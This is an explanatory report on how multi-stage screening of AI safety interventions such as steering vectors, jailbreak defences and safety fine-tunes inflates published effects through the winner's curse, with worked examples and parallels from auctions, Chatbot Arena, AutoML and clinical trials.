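# The winner's curse in multi-stage screening of AI safety interventions

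## How safety interventions are screened in stages

The winner's curse is the tendency of a winner's measured value to exceed its true value when the same measurement was used to pick the winner. The name comes from auctions, where bidders might each estimate the value of the same oil field. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated. The same thing happens in research when people measure many candidates with some error, pick the one with the best score and report that score.

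In AI safety, the candidates are interventions, meaning changes intended to make a model safer. A research group usually tests more than one version of an intervention. It may give dozens or hundreds of versions a short test, keep the best few, test those again and publish a figure for the one it finally selects. A version that does well by luck in an early test is more likely to be kept, so the published figure can overstate its benefit. The size of the overstatement depends on how many versions were tested, how noisy the tests were and which measurements went into the published figure.

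### Interventions and their measures

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while it writes, to push its answers towards or away from some behaviour. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to make and use one. Researchers record the activations at one layer for responses that show the behaviour and for responses that do not, and take the difference between the two averages. They then multiply this vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer, without changing the model's weights. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used steering as a safety defence in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, and one version of their honesty steering raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on an honesty benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2%.

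*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get round a model's safeguards and obtain output the model would normally refuse. A jailbreak defence is anything meant to make such prompts fail. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences by where they act: a guard model can screen the incoming prompt, another program can rewrite it, and a second guard can check the answer before the user sees it.

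In a safety fine-tune, developers continue training a model on selected examples until it declines harmful requests without an external filter. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, points out that most of the computation this requires happens during training and little is added to each later query, whereas many other defences need extra model calls for every request.

The simplest measure of all three is the harmful-response rate, which is the share of responses to test prompts that a judge, usually another language model, classifies as harmful. The attack success rate is the same share for prompts to which the testers have applied a jailbreak. Across the eight systems that Maple and colleagues tested, 11.08% of responses to plain prompts were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of responses to jailbreak prompts.

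Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Some studies count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, while others require an answer that fulfils the harmful request. Maple and colleagues give this difference as one reason they could not always reproduce published rates. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Luo and Han count a request as successful if any of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. Against Vicuna, an older open model, their undisguised harmful requests succeeded 58% of the time with 5 attempts and 94% with 36.

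Some studies report instead the share of the safety gap that an intervention closes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, define it for one benchmark as

share closed = (score after − score before) / (best possible score − score before).

In this report, "effect" means the change in a safety measure relative to the untreated model, in percentage points, and is positive when the model becomes safer. A defence that lowers the attack success rate from 19% to 12% has an effect of 7 points. We use points to keep figures comparable, because the same change can close different shares of the gap to 100%. A 30-point rise in safe answers closes half of the gap for a model that starts at 40% and three quarters for one that starts at 60%.

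### Many variants, few runs

A variant is one concrete version of an intervention, with every setting fixed. A few settings can produce many variants. Hundia and colleagues consider 22 layers and 5 strengths, which makes 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model. They study five behaviours in three models, so a full sweep takes 1,650 runs. For free-text answers they also compare three positions in the text from which to read the activations, which triples the count. Prompts and training data are also settings. For a fine-tune, the settings include the examples, the training objective and the length of training. Defences can also be combined, and Luo and Han had 16 configurations to test from five guard models that check finished answers.

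Trying each variant takes money or time. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as a search under a budget, because every trial of a layer and a strength requires the model to generate many answers and a judge model to score them. It describes exhaustive testing as impractical even with only those two settings, and allows 50 trials per search. On a model with 80 layers, nine strengths would already make 720 combinations. Fine-tuning takes more computation per variant. Chen and colleagues allow about half an hour on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor, for each training method, and their automated search scores roughly 150 methods. One run of each takes about 75 processor-hours, and five runs of each would take 375, not counting evaluation.

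Researchers often test each variant on few examples. Hundia and colleagues validate each multiple-choice setting on 50 questions and each free-text setting on 32. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of which internal features make good steering targets, uses 100 prompts at each steering strength. In its pilot runs, changing only the phrasing of the prompts moved the refusal rate by 3 to 4 points. If two variants differ by 2 points, a single 100-prompt test will often rank them in the wrong order.

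### The anatomy of a staged screen

Staging is a sensible response to this shortage. A stage is one round of testing, after which researchers drop some variants. It needs a selection set (the test items), a selection score (the number computed on those items to rank the variants) and a rule for which variants stay, such as "keep the best four". Often there is also a gate, a pass-or-fail condition that rules out variants that improve safety by ruining something else. Herbster and colleagues, for instance, choose the layer, strength and position with the highest honesty or compassion score among settings whose text keeps at least 90% of the baseline's coherence. Later stages have fewer variants, so researchers can give each one more runs or harder tests.

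Luo and Han's study of jailbreak defences illustrates the full screening process. They first reduced the set of attacks from 19 to five representative ones. Then they measured how each defence or combination of defences affected the quality of ordinary answers, and kept the top four configurations of each size. Of the 16 configurations that guard the output, 13 passed this stage. They tested the remaining configurations against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and selected two output-guard configurations that balanced protection, answer quality and memory use. Finally, they combined the winners from different points of the pipeline and repeated the tests of answer quality and protection.

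After the screen, they tested their most protective combination on two newer models with 200 harmful requests, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the earlier ones. The combination had previously cut attack success by 97.4% on average (a relative cut, so going from 50% to 5% counts as 90%). On the newer models, the cuts were 100.0% and 96.3%. These results are reassuring about this combination but less informative about the effect of selection, because the models and the requests changed at the same time.

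Runs and test items that played no part in choosing a variant are fresh data. Keeping them fresh takes some care. When Maple and colleagues selected jailbreaks for a benchmark, they tuned each one on about 15 development prompts against three models, kept the configurations with the highest attack success rates, and left those prompts out of the benchmark. They also meant to leave out every model that had helped to create or tune the attacks, but mistakenly included one of the three, a version of Qwen2.5-7B. They warn that the benchmark may overstate how far attacks degrade that model's safety.

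### Three selection procedures from 2026

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, steer models towards writing styles, such as rhyme or a formal tone, rather than towards safety, but their tuning procedure would work the same way for either. For each style, they try two layers and five whole-number strengths, and score each of the ten combinations on the model's answers to five randomly sampled questions. A judge model rates how strongly the style comes through and how coherent the text is, both from 0 to 100. They select the combination with the highest average style score, provided that its average coherence is at least 75. They then test strengths up to 0.5 above and below the selected one, in steps of 0.1, at the same layer and under the same rule. The search stops early if any combination reaches a style score of 90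 and meets the coherence threshold.

Subbiah and colleagues then report how well each style can be steered at its chosen setting, using the same judge and type of task as in tuning. They describe this as the best case. In a separate experiment, they apply the chosen settings to writing emails and summaries, where many styles come through less strongly. This experiment also uses a different judge and scale, so the drop has more than one possible cause.

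In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) select the best setting and report its score in the same step. They compare sources for a steering vector, where a source is the choice of which texts to run through the model and at which position to read the activations. One of their tasks is to make a model refuse. For every source and every method of building the vector, they vary the layer where they read the activations, the layer where they add the vector, and the strength. The model answers general questions that were not used to build the vector, and an answer counts as a success if it shows the target behaviour and remains readable. They report "the best accuracy over this grid" and call it the source's steering potential. Averaged over models, tasks and methods, the strongest source reached a success rate of 0.476 and the weakest 0.198. The aim is to rank sources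 that have all had the same search, not to predict how one setting would perform in use.

A screen-then-confirm protocol selects candidates in one set of runs and measures them in another. One example from outside AI safety is *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks* (Fiorini, Coppola and Liò, 2026), which compares designs for neural networks that process graphs, such as molecules. The screen took 1,890 runs over 14 datasets, using a reduced training budget and a single seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. For each dataset and each of two main mechanisms, the best of up to 72 configurations advanced. Fiorini and colleagues then trained the selected configurations at the full budget with five seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation over those five. The mean excludes the score that won the screen, which came from a shorter training run.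 Both stages used each benchmark's official division into training, validation and test data.

### A running example

The true effects of the variants in these studies are unknown, because a real screen yields only measurements. In an invented screen, the true effects are known and can be compared with the measurements. Suppose a team has 100 variants of an intervention, and their true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3. The typical variant helps a little, about a quarter make the model less safe, and roughly one in a hundred helps by 9 points or more.

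One run measures a variant's effect with an error that is also normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 6 points:

measured effect = true effect + error.

For a variant whose true effect is 2 points, 95% of single runs will fall between about −10 and +14. Across the whole pool, the measured effects have a variance of 45 (9 from true differences plus 36 from error) and a standard deviation of about 6.7. The share of this variance that comes from true differences between variants, 9/45 or 0.2, is the reliability of the measured effects, written h².

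The error of 6 points is realistic for small tests. If a model gives harmful answers about half the time, a rate measured on 50 independent prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, and one measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of 5. The spread of 3 points between variants is a more arbitrary assumption, chosen to represent the harder case in which many variants have similar, modest benefits and the researchers want the best one. Some real screens are much easier. In one of Hundia and colleagues' tests, the best layer took a model from 24% to 98%, a change that no plausible amount of noise would produce.

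For now, we assume that every run uses a new seed and new test items, so errors are independent between runs. Real screens often reuse the seed, the test items, or both.

The team tests all 100 variants, keeps some, perhaps tests those again, and publishes one number for the variant it finally selects. A reader will probably take that number as the effect to expect from this variant on new prompts. It could also be read as the best effect that any variant in the pool can achieve, which is closer to what Ye and colleagues mean by potential. The number is an average over certain runs, and some of those runs may also have been used to select the variant. This raises the question of what the number estimates.

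## The bias of the best score

In the simplest version of the invented screen, the team runs each of its 100 variants once, selects the one with the highest measured effect and publishes that measurement. The published measurement is too high on average, even though each of the 100 measurements is unbiased, meaning that repeated measurements of the same variant would average out to its true effect.

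### From oil leases to decision analysis

In 1971 three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little on leases they won at sealed auctions in the Gulf of Mexico. They blamed winning bidders' tendency to overestimate what a tract was worth. A company's estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, presented a mathematical model of sealed auctions that supported this argument and extended it well beyond oil.

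Unlike in an auction, one team in a screen estimates the values of many objects. This is closer to the situation Harrison and March studied in 1984, in which a decision maker picks an option based on an estimate. They called the difference between the outcome and the estimate "postdecision surprise". *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

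### Why the highest measurement is too high

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes only a few lines. Write m for a variant's measured effect and θ for its true effect. Let s be the variant with the highest measured effect, which the team selects, and b the variant with the highest true effect, which the team cannot see. Then

m_s − θ_s ≥ m_s − θ_b ≥ m_b − θ_b.

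The left inequality holds because no variant has a higher true effect than b, and the right one because no variant has a higher measured effect than s. If we repeat the screen many times on the same pool, b is the same variant every time, so its measurement error, m_b − θ_b, averages zero. The selected variant's error, on the far left, is always at least as large, so its average cannot be below zero. The average is above zero whenever noise sometimes puts another variant ahead of b.

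The proof assumes only that each measurement is unbiased and that the team picks the highest. The errors don't have to be normal or independent of each other.

### How large the bias is

The size of the bias depends on the distribution. In the extreme case where all the variants are equally good and the errors are normal and independent, the winner's lead is pure luck. In Smith and Winkler's calculations, which Ben-Haim reproduces, the highest of four measurements exceeds the truth by 1.03 standard deviations of the error on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. These multipliers are the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, written κ_K. For 100 variants it is 2.51, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds only about one standard deviation. The common shortcut √(2 ln K) is too high for most realistic screens, giving 1.67 for four variants and 3.03 for 100.

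When the variants truly differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the formula for normal true effects and normal errors. With independent errors it is

inflation = (1 − h²) × σ × κ_K,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects across the pool and h² is their reliability. It takes two steps to get there. The highest of K measured effects lies σ × κ_K above the pool's mean, on average. A variant that measures some distance above the mean truly lies only h² times that distance above it, because the rest of the variation in measured effects is error. So the winner keeps the share h² of its lead when someone measures it again, and the share 1 − h² is inflation. Animal breeders know the same relation as the breeder's equation. If they select parents on a measured trait, the offspring inherit only the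 heritable share of the parents' advantage.

In the running example, σ is 6.7 points, κ is 2.51 and h² is 0.2. The winner's measured effect is on average 16.8 points above the pool's mean of 2, so the team publishes 18.8. Only a fifth of the lead is real, which makes the winner's true effect 5.4 points. The inflation is about 13.5 points. Here is the same calculation for pools of other sizes, with all entries in points except κ and each rounded separately:

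| Variants tested | κ | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect | Inflation | Best true effect in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.4 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 23.7 | 6.3 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

A larger search finds better variants, but the published measurement grows much faster than the true effect. Going from 10 variants to 100 raises the measurement by 6.5 points and the true effect by 1.3.

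These are averages over many screens. Across screens with 100 variants, the winner's true effect has a mean of 5.4 points and a standard deviation of about 2.7, so roughly one winner in forty makes the model less safe. The inflation also varies, but it is large enough here that the published figure would be too high in almost every screen.

Reducing noise would lower the published score and help the team pick a better variant. If the team ran every variant four times and averaged the scores, the error variance would fall from 36 to 9 and h² would rise to 0.5. The winner would then measure 12.6 points and have a true value of 7.3. This would take 400 runs instead of 100.

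So far we have treated the variants' errors as independent, but they are often correlated because teams tend to score all variants on the same prompts and compare them with the same run of the untreated model. If those prompts happen to be easy to refuse, every variant looks good. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options, each equally likely to be measured too high or too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is measured too high, so the winner is overestimated on average. If the errors always agree, the winner is measured too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias disappears.

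Hu and Tang handle this by splitting the error into a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to each. Only the specific part can change the ranking, so only that part goes into σ and h². Suppose half of the error variance in the running example is shared, which is roughly what they found among rewritten prompts. The winner's measured score would be 15.0 points and its true value 6.3, so the inflation would fall from 13.5 points to 8.7. The shared error still makes the published figure less certain, but it doesn't bias it in either direction.

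### Three gaps with one name

People use "winner's curse" for more than one quantity. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes three of them for companies that run randomised experiments and then adopt the best-performing treatment.

The selective winner's curse is the selected variant's measured effect minus its own true effect. This is what "inflation" means here, and it matters to anyone who wants to know how the selected variant will perform. The global winner's curse is the same measured effect minus the true effect of the best variant in the pool. It matters if someone reads the published number as the most that this kind of intervention can achieve. Regret is the true effect of the best variant minus the true effect of the selected one, or what the team loses by picking the wrong variant. The three are tied together by simple arithmetic:

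inflation = gap to the truly best variant + regret.

In the running example, the best of the 100 variants is truly worth 9.5 points on average. The inflation of 13.5 points is the sum of a 9.3-point gap between the published figure and the best variant's true effect, and a regret of 4.2 points. The published figure of 18.8 is more than three times the winner's true effect and about twice the best true effect in the pool, so it would be a poor estimate of either.

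These quantities are easy to confuse. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave an example with three options whose true values are −1, 0 and 1, measured with an error of standard deviation 1, and reported an expected disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 and attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation. Subtracting the value of the truly best option from the highest estimate, instead of the value of the selected option, gives the old figure, and it also gives the old figures at the other spacings in their table that are easy to check by hand. The difference of 0.32 is the regret. In this example, the truly best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

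The winner's curse fades as the options get further apart, so it has little effect on a screen with one clearly superior variant. In the corrected figures, when the true values are −3, 0 and 3, the disappointment is 0.07 and the pick is right 98% of the time.

The best course for a team depends on which gap it cares about. Regret depends only on which variant the team picks, so adjusting the published number afterwards cannot reduce it. Berman and colleagues find that corrections that do well on one of the three quantities can do badly on another.

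### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this bias in AI concerns the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants there before a release and could then publish only the best one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for vision models.

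Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they simulated the benefit. They drew variants from a family with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text. Under the normal model the gain is σ × κ_K, so these results imply spreads between variants of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. Each result mostly reflects the spread used in the simulation.

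The site's operators objected on these grounds in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. They also pointed out that the simulation mixes true differences between variants with random error, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair objection to the size of the claim, because the gain of σ × κ_K is the winner's whole lead and only the share 1 − h² is inflation. The operators ran their own simulation with identical submissions, so that any lead was luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a lead of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

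Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of around 21 points. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the intervals overlap and the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, but anyone who publishes the best of several scores benefits from that noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would overstate its true score by about 22 on average. The operators put the overstatement at 11, which implies a standard error of only about 5. So the two sides agree on the mechanism, and much of their disagreement about luck depends on how many votes each variant gets before the company chooses.

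New votes after release do reduce the bias, as the operators also argue, but only gradually if the old votes still count. A score that pools 2,000 votes from before the choice with 2,000 from after it keeps about half of the original inflation.

The rules have changed since. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published a policy of sharing an unreleased model's results privately with its developer. In their 2025 reply, the operators promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 2026, drops the threshold of ten. Developers may still test several variants, but the score of any model tested anonymously before release counts as preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes. The policy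 doesn't define "enough" or require anyone to disclose the number of variants. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule.

### A measured bias well below the textbook bound

Chatbot Arena shows how hard it is for outsiders to measure score inflation. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) could measure something close to it because they audited their own software, an AutoML system that automatically tries out machine-learning models on a dataset and returns the best one. The system scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score, while two established rivals selected on training data and used the test data once. Under these unequal conditions, it appeared to beat the rivals, winning on 57.1% of 513 datasets.

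Zhang and Zhao reran part of the comparison. In each search, they recorded the highest test score among the candidates and the test score of the candidate they would have chosen on separate validation data. The average difference was 0.11 percentage points of accuracy after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after 80. A common textbook approximation multiplies the standard error of one test score by √(2 ln K), where K is the number of candidates. For 80 candidates it had predicted a difference of 1.30 points, about five times too much.

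Zhang and Zhao attribute the gap between the bound and their measurement mainly to shared test rows. All the candidates in a search faced the same rows, so an unusually easy test set raised every score without giving any candidate an advantage. The approximation also overstates κ and assumes that all candidates are equally good. On two thirds of the datasets the measured difference was exactly zero, because the candidate chosen on validation data also had the highest test score. Zhang and Zhao add that the two figures measure slightly different things. Both start from the highest score, but the bound is the distance to the average candidate, and their measurement is the distance to a candidate that had already been chosen well. Few of their searches reached 80 candidates, so the last point on the curve rests on less evidence than it seems to.

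So anyone who applies the textbook formula to a screen with shared test items should treat the result as an upper limit. The bias may still be larger on smaller test sets. The median test set in this study had 6,000 rows, which gives a standard error of about 0.56 points. A safety test with 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 points. If the bias were again about half a standard error, it would be around 2.4 points.

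Even 0.27 points mattered, because the system's median lead over its better rival on the classification datasets was only 0.10. When Zhang and Zhao corrected the whole protocol, the system's share of wins on the rerun datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Selection on the test data explains only a small part of that fall. In a direct comparison on 104 datasets, it raised the win rate by 4.8 percentage points. Most of the rest of the fall came about because the system had used more computing time than its rivals.

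### What else can make a result shrink

A published effect can shrink later for reasons other than the winner's curse, and a repeat measurement helps to distinguish the causes. Suppose the team retests its selected variant with new seeds and new prompts of the same kind, on the same model and with the same judge. The average drop from the first measurement to the second is the winner's curse.

Some problems remain after such a repeat. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Hu and Tang use the term "regressional Goodhart" for the case where selection picks up noise in the measure, which is the winner's curse. But a measure can also be consistently wrong. If a steering vector makes a model write vague answers that the judge misclassifies as refusals, the vector will score just as well on fresh prompts, and the team will only notice if it checks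 the judge. A variant can also have a real effect on the original model and task but lose it on a newer model or a different kind of text. Both this and the winner's curse could have contributed to the weaker style effects that Subbiah and colleagues saw when they moved from tuning to emails. Separately, a jailbreak defence can do worse in use because attackers adapt to it.

Publication bias is the same selection effect on a larger scale. If researchers are more likely to publish studies with large effects, the published effects will be too large on average, and readers can't tell how many studies went unpublished. In p-hacking, a researcher tries different analyses of the same data until one gives a statistically significant result. The winner's curse can occur without either. A team could choose its analysis in advance, follow it exactly and publish all 100 measurements, and its winner's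 score would still be inflated.

### Why the number matters if the pick is good

One might reply that none of this matters much, because the team still picked a good variant. There is a lot to this. A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and that the decision itself need not be bad. In the running example, picking the highest score is the best the team can do with its data. Every variant has the same noise and the same prior odds of being good, so correcting the scores would pull them all towards the mean without changing their order. The winner is worth 5.4 points, compared with 2 for a variant picked at random. (If some variants had noisier measurements than others, the highest score would no longer always be the best pick.)

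The team can ignore the inflation if it is only choosing which variant to keep and the variants all cost the same, but people also use the best score for other decisions.

Comparing the best scores from different searches can favor the worse intervention. Suppose a second team tests four variants of a safety fine-tune, with the same noise and spread as the first team's search but a higher average effect, 5 points. Its best variant scores 11.9 points and has a true effect of 6.4. The first team's steering vector scores 18.8 but has a true effect of 5.4. Anyone who compares the published scores will choose the steering vector, which scored higher because its developers tested more variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the same reversal on Chatbot Arena, where a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one by submitting more private variants.

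Developers also use the number to weigh trade-offs. Suppose the steering vector lowers a capability score by 4 points, and the developers accept a loss of one point of capability for every two points of safety. They then need a safety effect of at least 8 points. The vector easily passes if its effect is 18.8 points but fails if it is 5.4. Berman and colleagues describe a similar problem for companies that must decide whether a new version improves on a well-tested default by enough to justify the cost of switching.

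Finally, researchers use earlier results to decide how large the next study should be. The number of runs needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a true effect of 5.4 points requires about twelve times as many runs as one of 18.8. With an error of 6 points per run, a team that believed the published figure of 18.8 would think one run was enough, since an effect that large would be statistically significant at the 5% level 88% of the time. For an effect of 5.4 points, the chance is about 14%, and the team would need about ten runs to raise it to 80%. After one run, the team would most likely conclude that a variant that works had failed to replicate.

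## What a second and third stage do to the inflation

Teams rarely publish the best of 100 single runs. They usually retest the leading variants first, which only partly corrects the winner's curse. Every stage that ends in a choice adds new inflation to the measurements used to make that choice. Inflation from earlier stages carries into the published figure only if the team includes the earlier measurements in the average.

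### Two stages, step by step

Suppose the team in the running example runs all 100 variants once, keeps the ten with the highest scores, runs each of the ten another three times, and picks the one with the best average on the new runs.

The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. (For a pool of exactly 100 the figure is 1.73, which makes little difference here.) Measured effects have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so the ten survivors' measured effects average 11.8 points above the pool's mean of 2, or about 13.8. Only a fifth of that lead is real, so their true effects average 4.4 points.

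The survivors still differ a lot from each other. One noisy run says little about any single variant, so the standard deviation of their true effects is about 2.7 points, hardly less than the 3 points of the whole pool. Treating the survivors as roughly normal, the second stage is then a small screen of its own:

- The average of three runs has an error variance of 36/3 = 12. Adding the true variance of 7.5 gives 19.5, a standard deviation of 4.4 points.
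- The reliability is 7.5/19.5, or 0.38.
- The best of ten lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average, which is 6.8 points. Its stage-two average is therefore 4.4 + 6.8 = 11.2.
- Of the 6.8 points, 38% is real, or 2.6 points. The winner is truly worth 4.4 + 2.6 = 7.0.

The second stage takes 30 extra runs and leads to a better pick, worth 7.0 points instead of 5.4. Using all 130 runs in a single stage would give at best about 6.4. But the stage-two average is still 4.2 points too high, even though every run in it was new, because the team used those runs to choose the winner.

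The team now has several figures it could publish (each rounded separately):

| Runs in the published figure | Average value | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's first run only | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| The three stage-two runs | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| All four runs | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| New runs made after the final choice | 7.0 | 0 |

Pooling all four runs inflates the estimate more than using only the last three, because the first run's score includes the luck that helped the intervention pass the first stage. Choosing the winner on all four runs, instead of only the new ones, would make little difference to the pick or to the pooled inflation.

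The ten survivors' average on the stage-two runs is an unbiased estimate of their average true effect, with no correction needed, because nobody has yet used that data to choose among them. In this example, the average falls from 13.8 in stage one to 4.4 in stage two. A team that sees such a drop knows how much of the survivors' stage-one average was luck, and can expect the stage-two winner's score to fall again in stage three.

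If only one variant survives the first stage, the second stage adds no inflation. In the sheaf-network benchmark by Fiorini and colleagues, one configuration of each mechanism advanced for each dataset, so the five confirming runs involved no further choice within a mechanism. However, advancing only one variant leads to a worse pick, which in the running example would be worth 5.4 points.

### Adding a third stage

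Now suppose the team keeps the best three of the ten after stage two, gives each ten new runs and picks the best on those. By the same steps, the winner's true effect is about 7.7 points and its stage-three average is about 8.7, so the new inflation is only about one point. The inflation shrinks partly because the team chooses from fewer variants at each stage, which lowers the multiplier κ from 2.51 to 1.54 to 0.85. Each surviving variant also gets more runs, which lowers the error variance from 36 to 12 to 3.6.

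Pooling all 14 of the winner's runs would overstate its effect by about 1.6 points. Luck from the earlier stages still inflates the average, but less so because ten of the 14 runs come from the last stage.

Only estimates from fresh data are free of inflation. Fresh data means new prompts as well as new runs, because a variant that happened to suit the stage-one prompts will suit them again when they are reused.

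An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. The average of three confirming runs has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the two-stage team averaged three such runs with its earlier four, the result would be less variable but 2.8 points too high on average, and its typical error (root mean squared error) would also be about 3.5 points. With ten confirming runs, the typical error would be 1.9 points for the new runs alone and 2.1 points for the pooled average. A team with very few runs left therefore has some reason to pool, as long as its readers know that the result tends to be too high. Unbiased estimates are safer for comparing teams, because the upward bias in pooled estimates favours teams that searched more.

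### What clinical trials have found

Medical statisticians have studied almost the same procedure for decades. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021) defines a multi-arm multi-stage trial as one that compares several treatments with a common control and can stop some of the treatments early. A drop-the-losers trial is a version that drops the worst-performing treatments at each stage and usually keeps the control group. The treatments correspond to variants and the control to the untreated model.

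In the simplest case there are two stages, and only the best treatment goes on to the second. Bowden, Brannath and Glimm (2014), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean*, simulated this design with six treatments. When all six were equally good and both stages equally precise, the pooled average was too high by 0.89 of its own standard error. The highest of six first-stage measurements is on average 1.27 standard errors too high, and the second stage adds no bias, so averaging the two gives a bias of 0.63. The pooled average has a standard error of 0.71 on the same scale, and 0.63/0.71 is 0.89. When the first stage's standard error was twice the second's, the first stage got a fifth of the weight and the bias fell to 0.57 of the pooled average's standard error.

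The bias also fell as one treatment's lead over the other five grew. It was 0.78 with a lead of one standard error (of a single stage) and 0.64 with a lead of 1.5. It went to zero as the lead grew towards five, because the best treatment then didn't need luck to win.

*Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean* (Bowden and Glimm, 2013) added another stage, narrowing three treatments to two and then to one. In units of a single stage's standard error, the pooled estimate was 0.377 too high when the three treatments were equally effective and 0.111 too high when their true effects ranged from 0 to 2. A 95% confidence interval should lie entirely above the truth 2.5% of the time, but the pooled estimate's interval did so 6.4% of the time with three equally effective treatments and 13.0% with eight.

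In their simulations, three-stage trials picked the truly best treatment more often than two-stage trials with the same number of patients, which is why people add stages anyway. The advantage was larger with five or six treatments than with three. The estimate from the last stage alone was unbiased, but with three treatments its mean squared error was about two and a half times that of the pooled estimate. Pooling looks better here than in the running example, mainly because picking from three treatments creates much less bias than picking from 100 variants. Other estimators use some of the earlier data and are still unbiased.

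*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, a review by Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), reaches the same general conclusion about drop-the-losers trials. The bias tends to be largest when the treatments are equally good, it grows with their number, and it is minimal when one is distinctly better than the rest. The review also quotes the rule "the better the selection, the worse the bias". This holds when a team improves its pick by testing more variants at the same precision, but extra runs per variant improve the pick and also reduce the inflation.

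*Impact of lack-of-benefit stopping rules on treatment effect estimates*, a study of trials with one treatment and several stages, found that the selection bias was generally small, though larger when the decision came early and rested on little data. A safety screen often starts with dozens of variants, many of them similar, and makes its harshest cut after one short test, so it would be unwise to assume that its bias is also small. Trial statisticians don't always follow their own advice on bias. Of 22 multi-arm multi-stage trials that Robertson and colleagues found for their 2022 review, two reported an estimate adjusted for it.

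Selection also distorts the scores of dropped interventions. *A multi-arm multi-stage clinical trial design for binary outcomes* simulates a tuberculosis trial in which one treatment truly improved the success rate by 13 percentage points. Under one design, 10% of simulated trials dropped this treatment at the first analysis. In those trials, its measured effect was 18.2 points too low on average, so it appeared to do harm. A low score in a first-stage screen is weak evidence that an intervention doesn't work, and a paper that lists dropped variants with their single-run scores will make many of them look worse than they are.

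### Successive halving

*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) describes successive halving, a standard algorithm for this kind of search. Machine-learning researchers use it to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training a model. The algorithm divides a total budget equally among rounds. In each round, it divides that round's share equally among the surviving candidates, ranks them on their results so far, and discards the worse half. It stops when one candidate is left.

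With 64 variants and 384 runs, there would be six rounds of 64 runs. All 64 variants get one run each, then 32 get two more each, 16 get four more each, and so on until the last two get 32 more each. The winner ends up with 63 runs, while half the variants have only one.

Successive halving gives few runs to variants that are clearly worse and saves the long comparisons for those with similar scores. Giving every variant enough runs to separate the best from its closest rival would waste most of the budget on the clearly worse ones. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that successive halving returns the best candidate if the budget exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much worse the other candidates are and how quickly the scores converge. In their experiments, it typically reached comparable test accuracy about ten times faster than the baselines.

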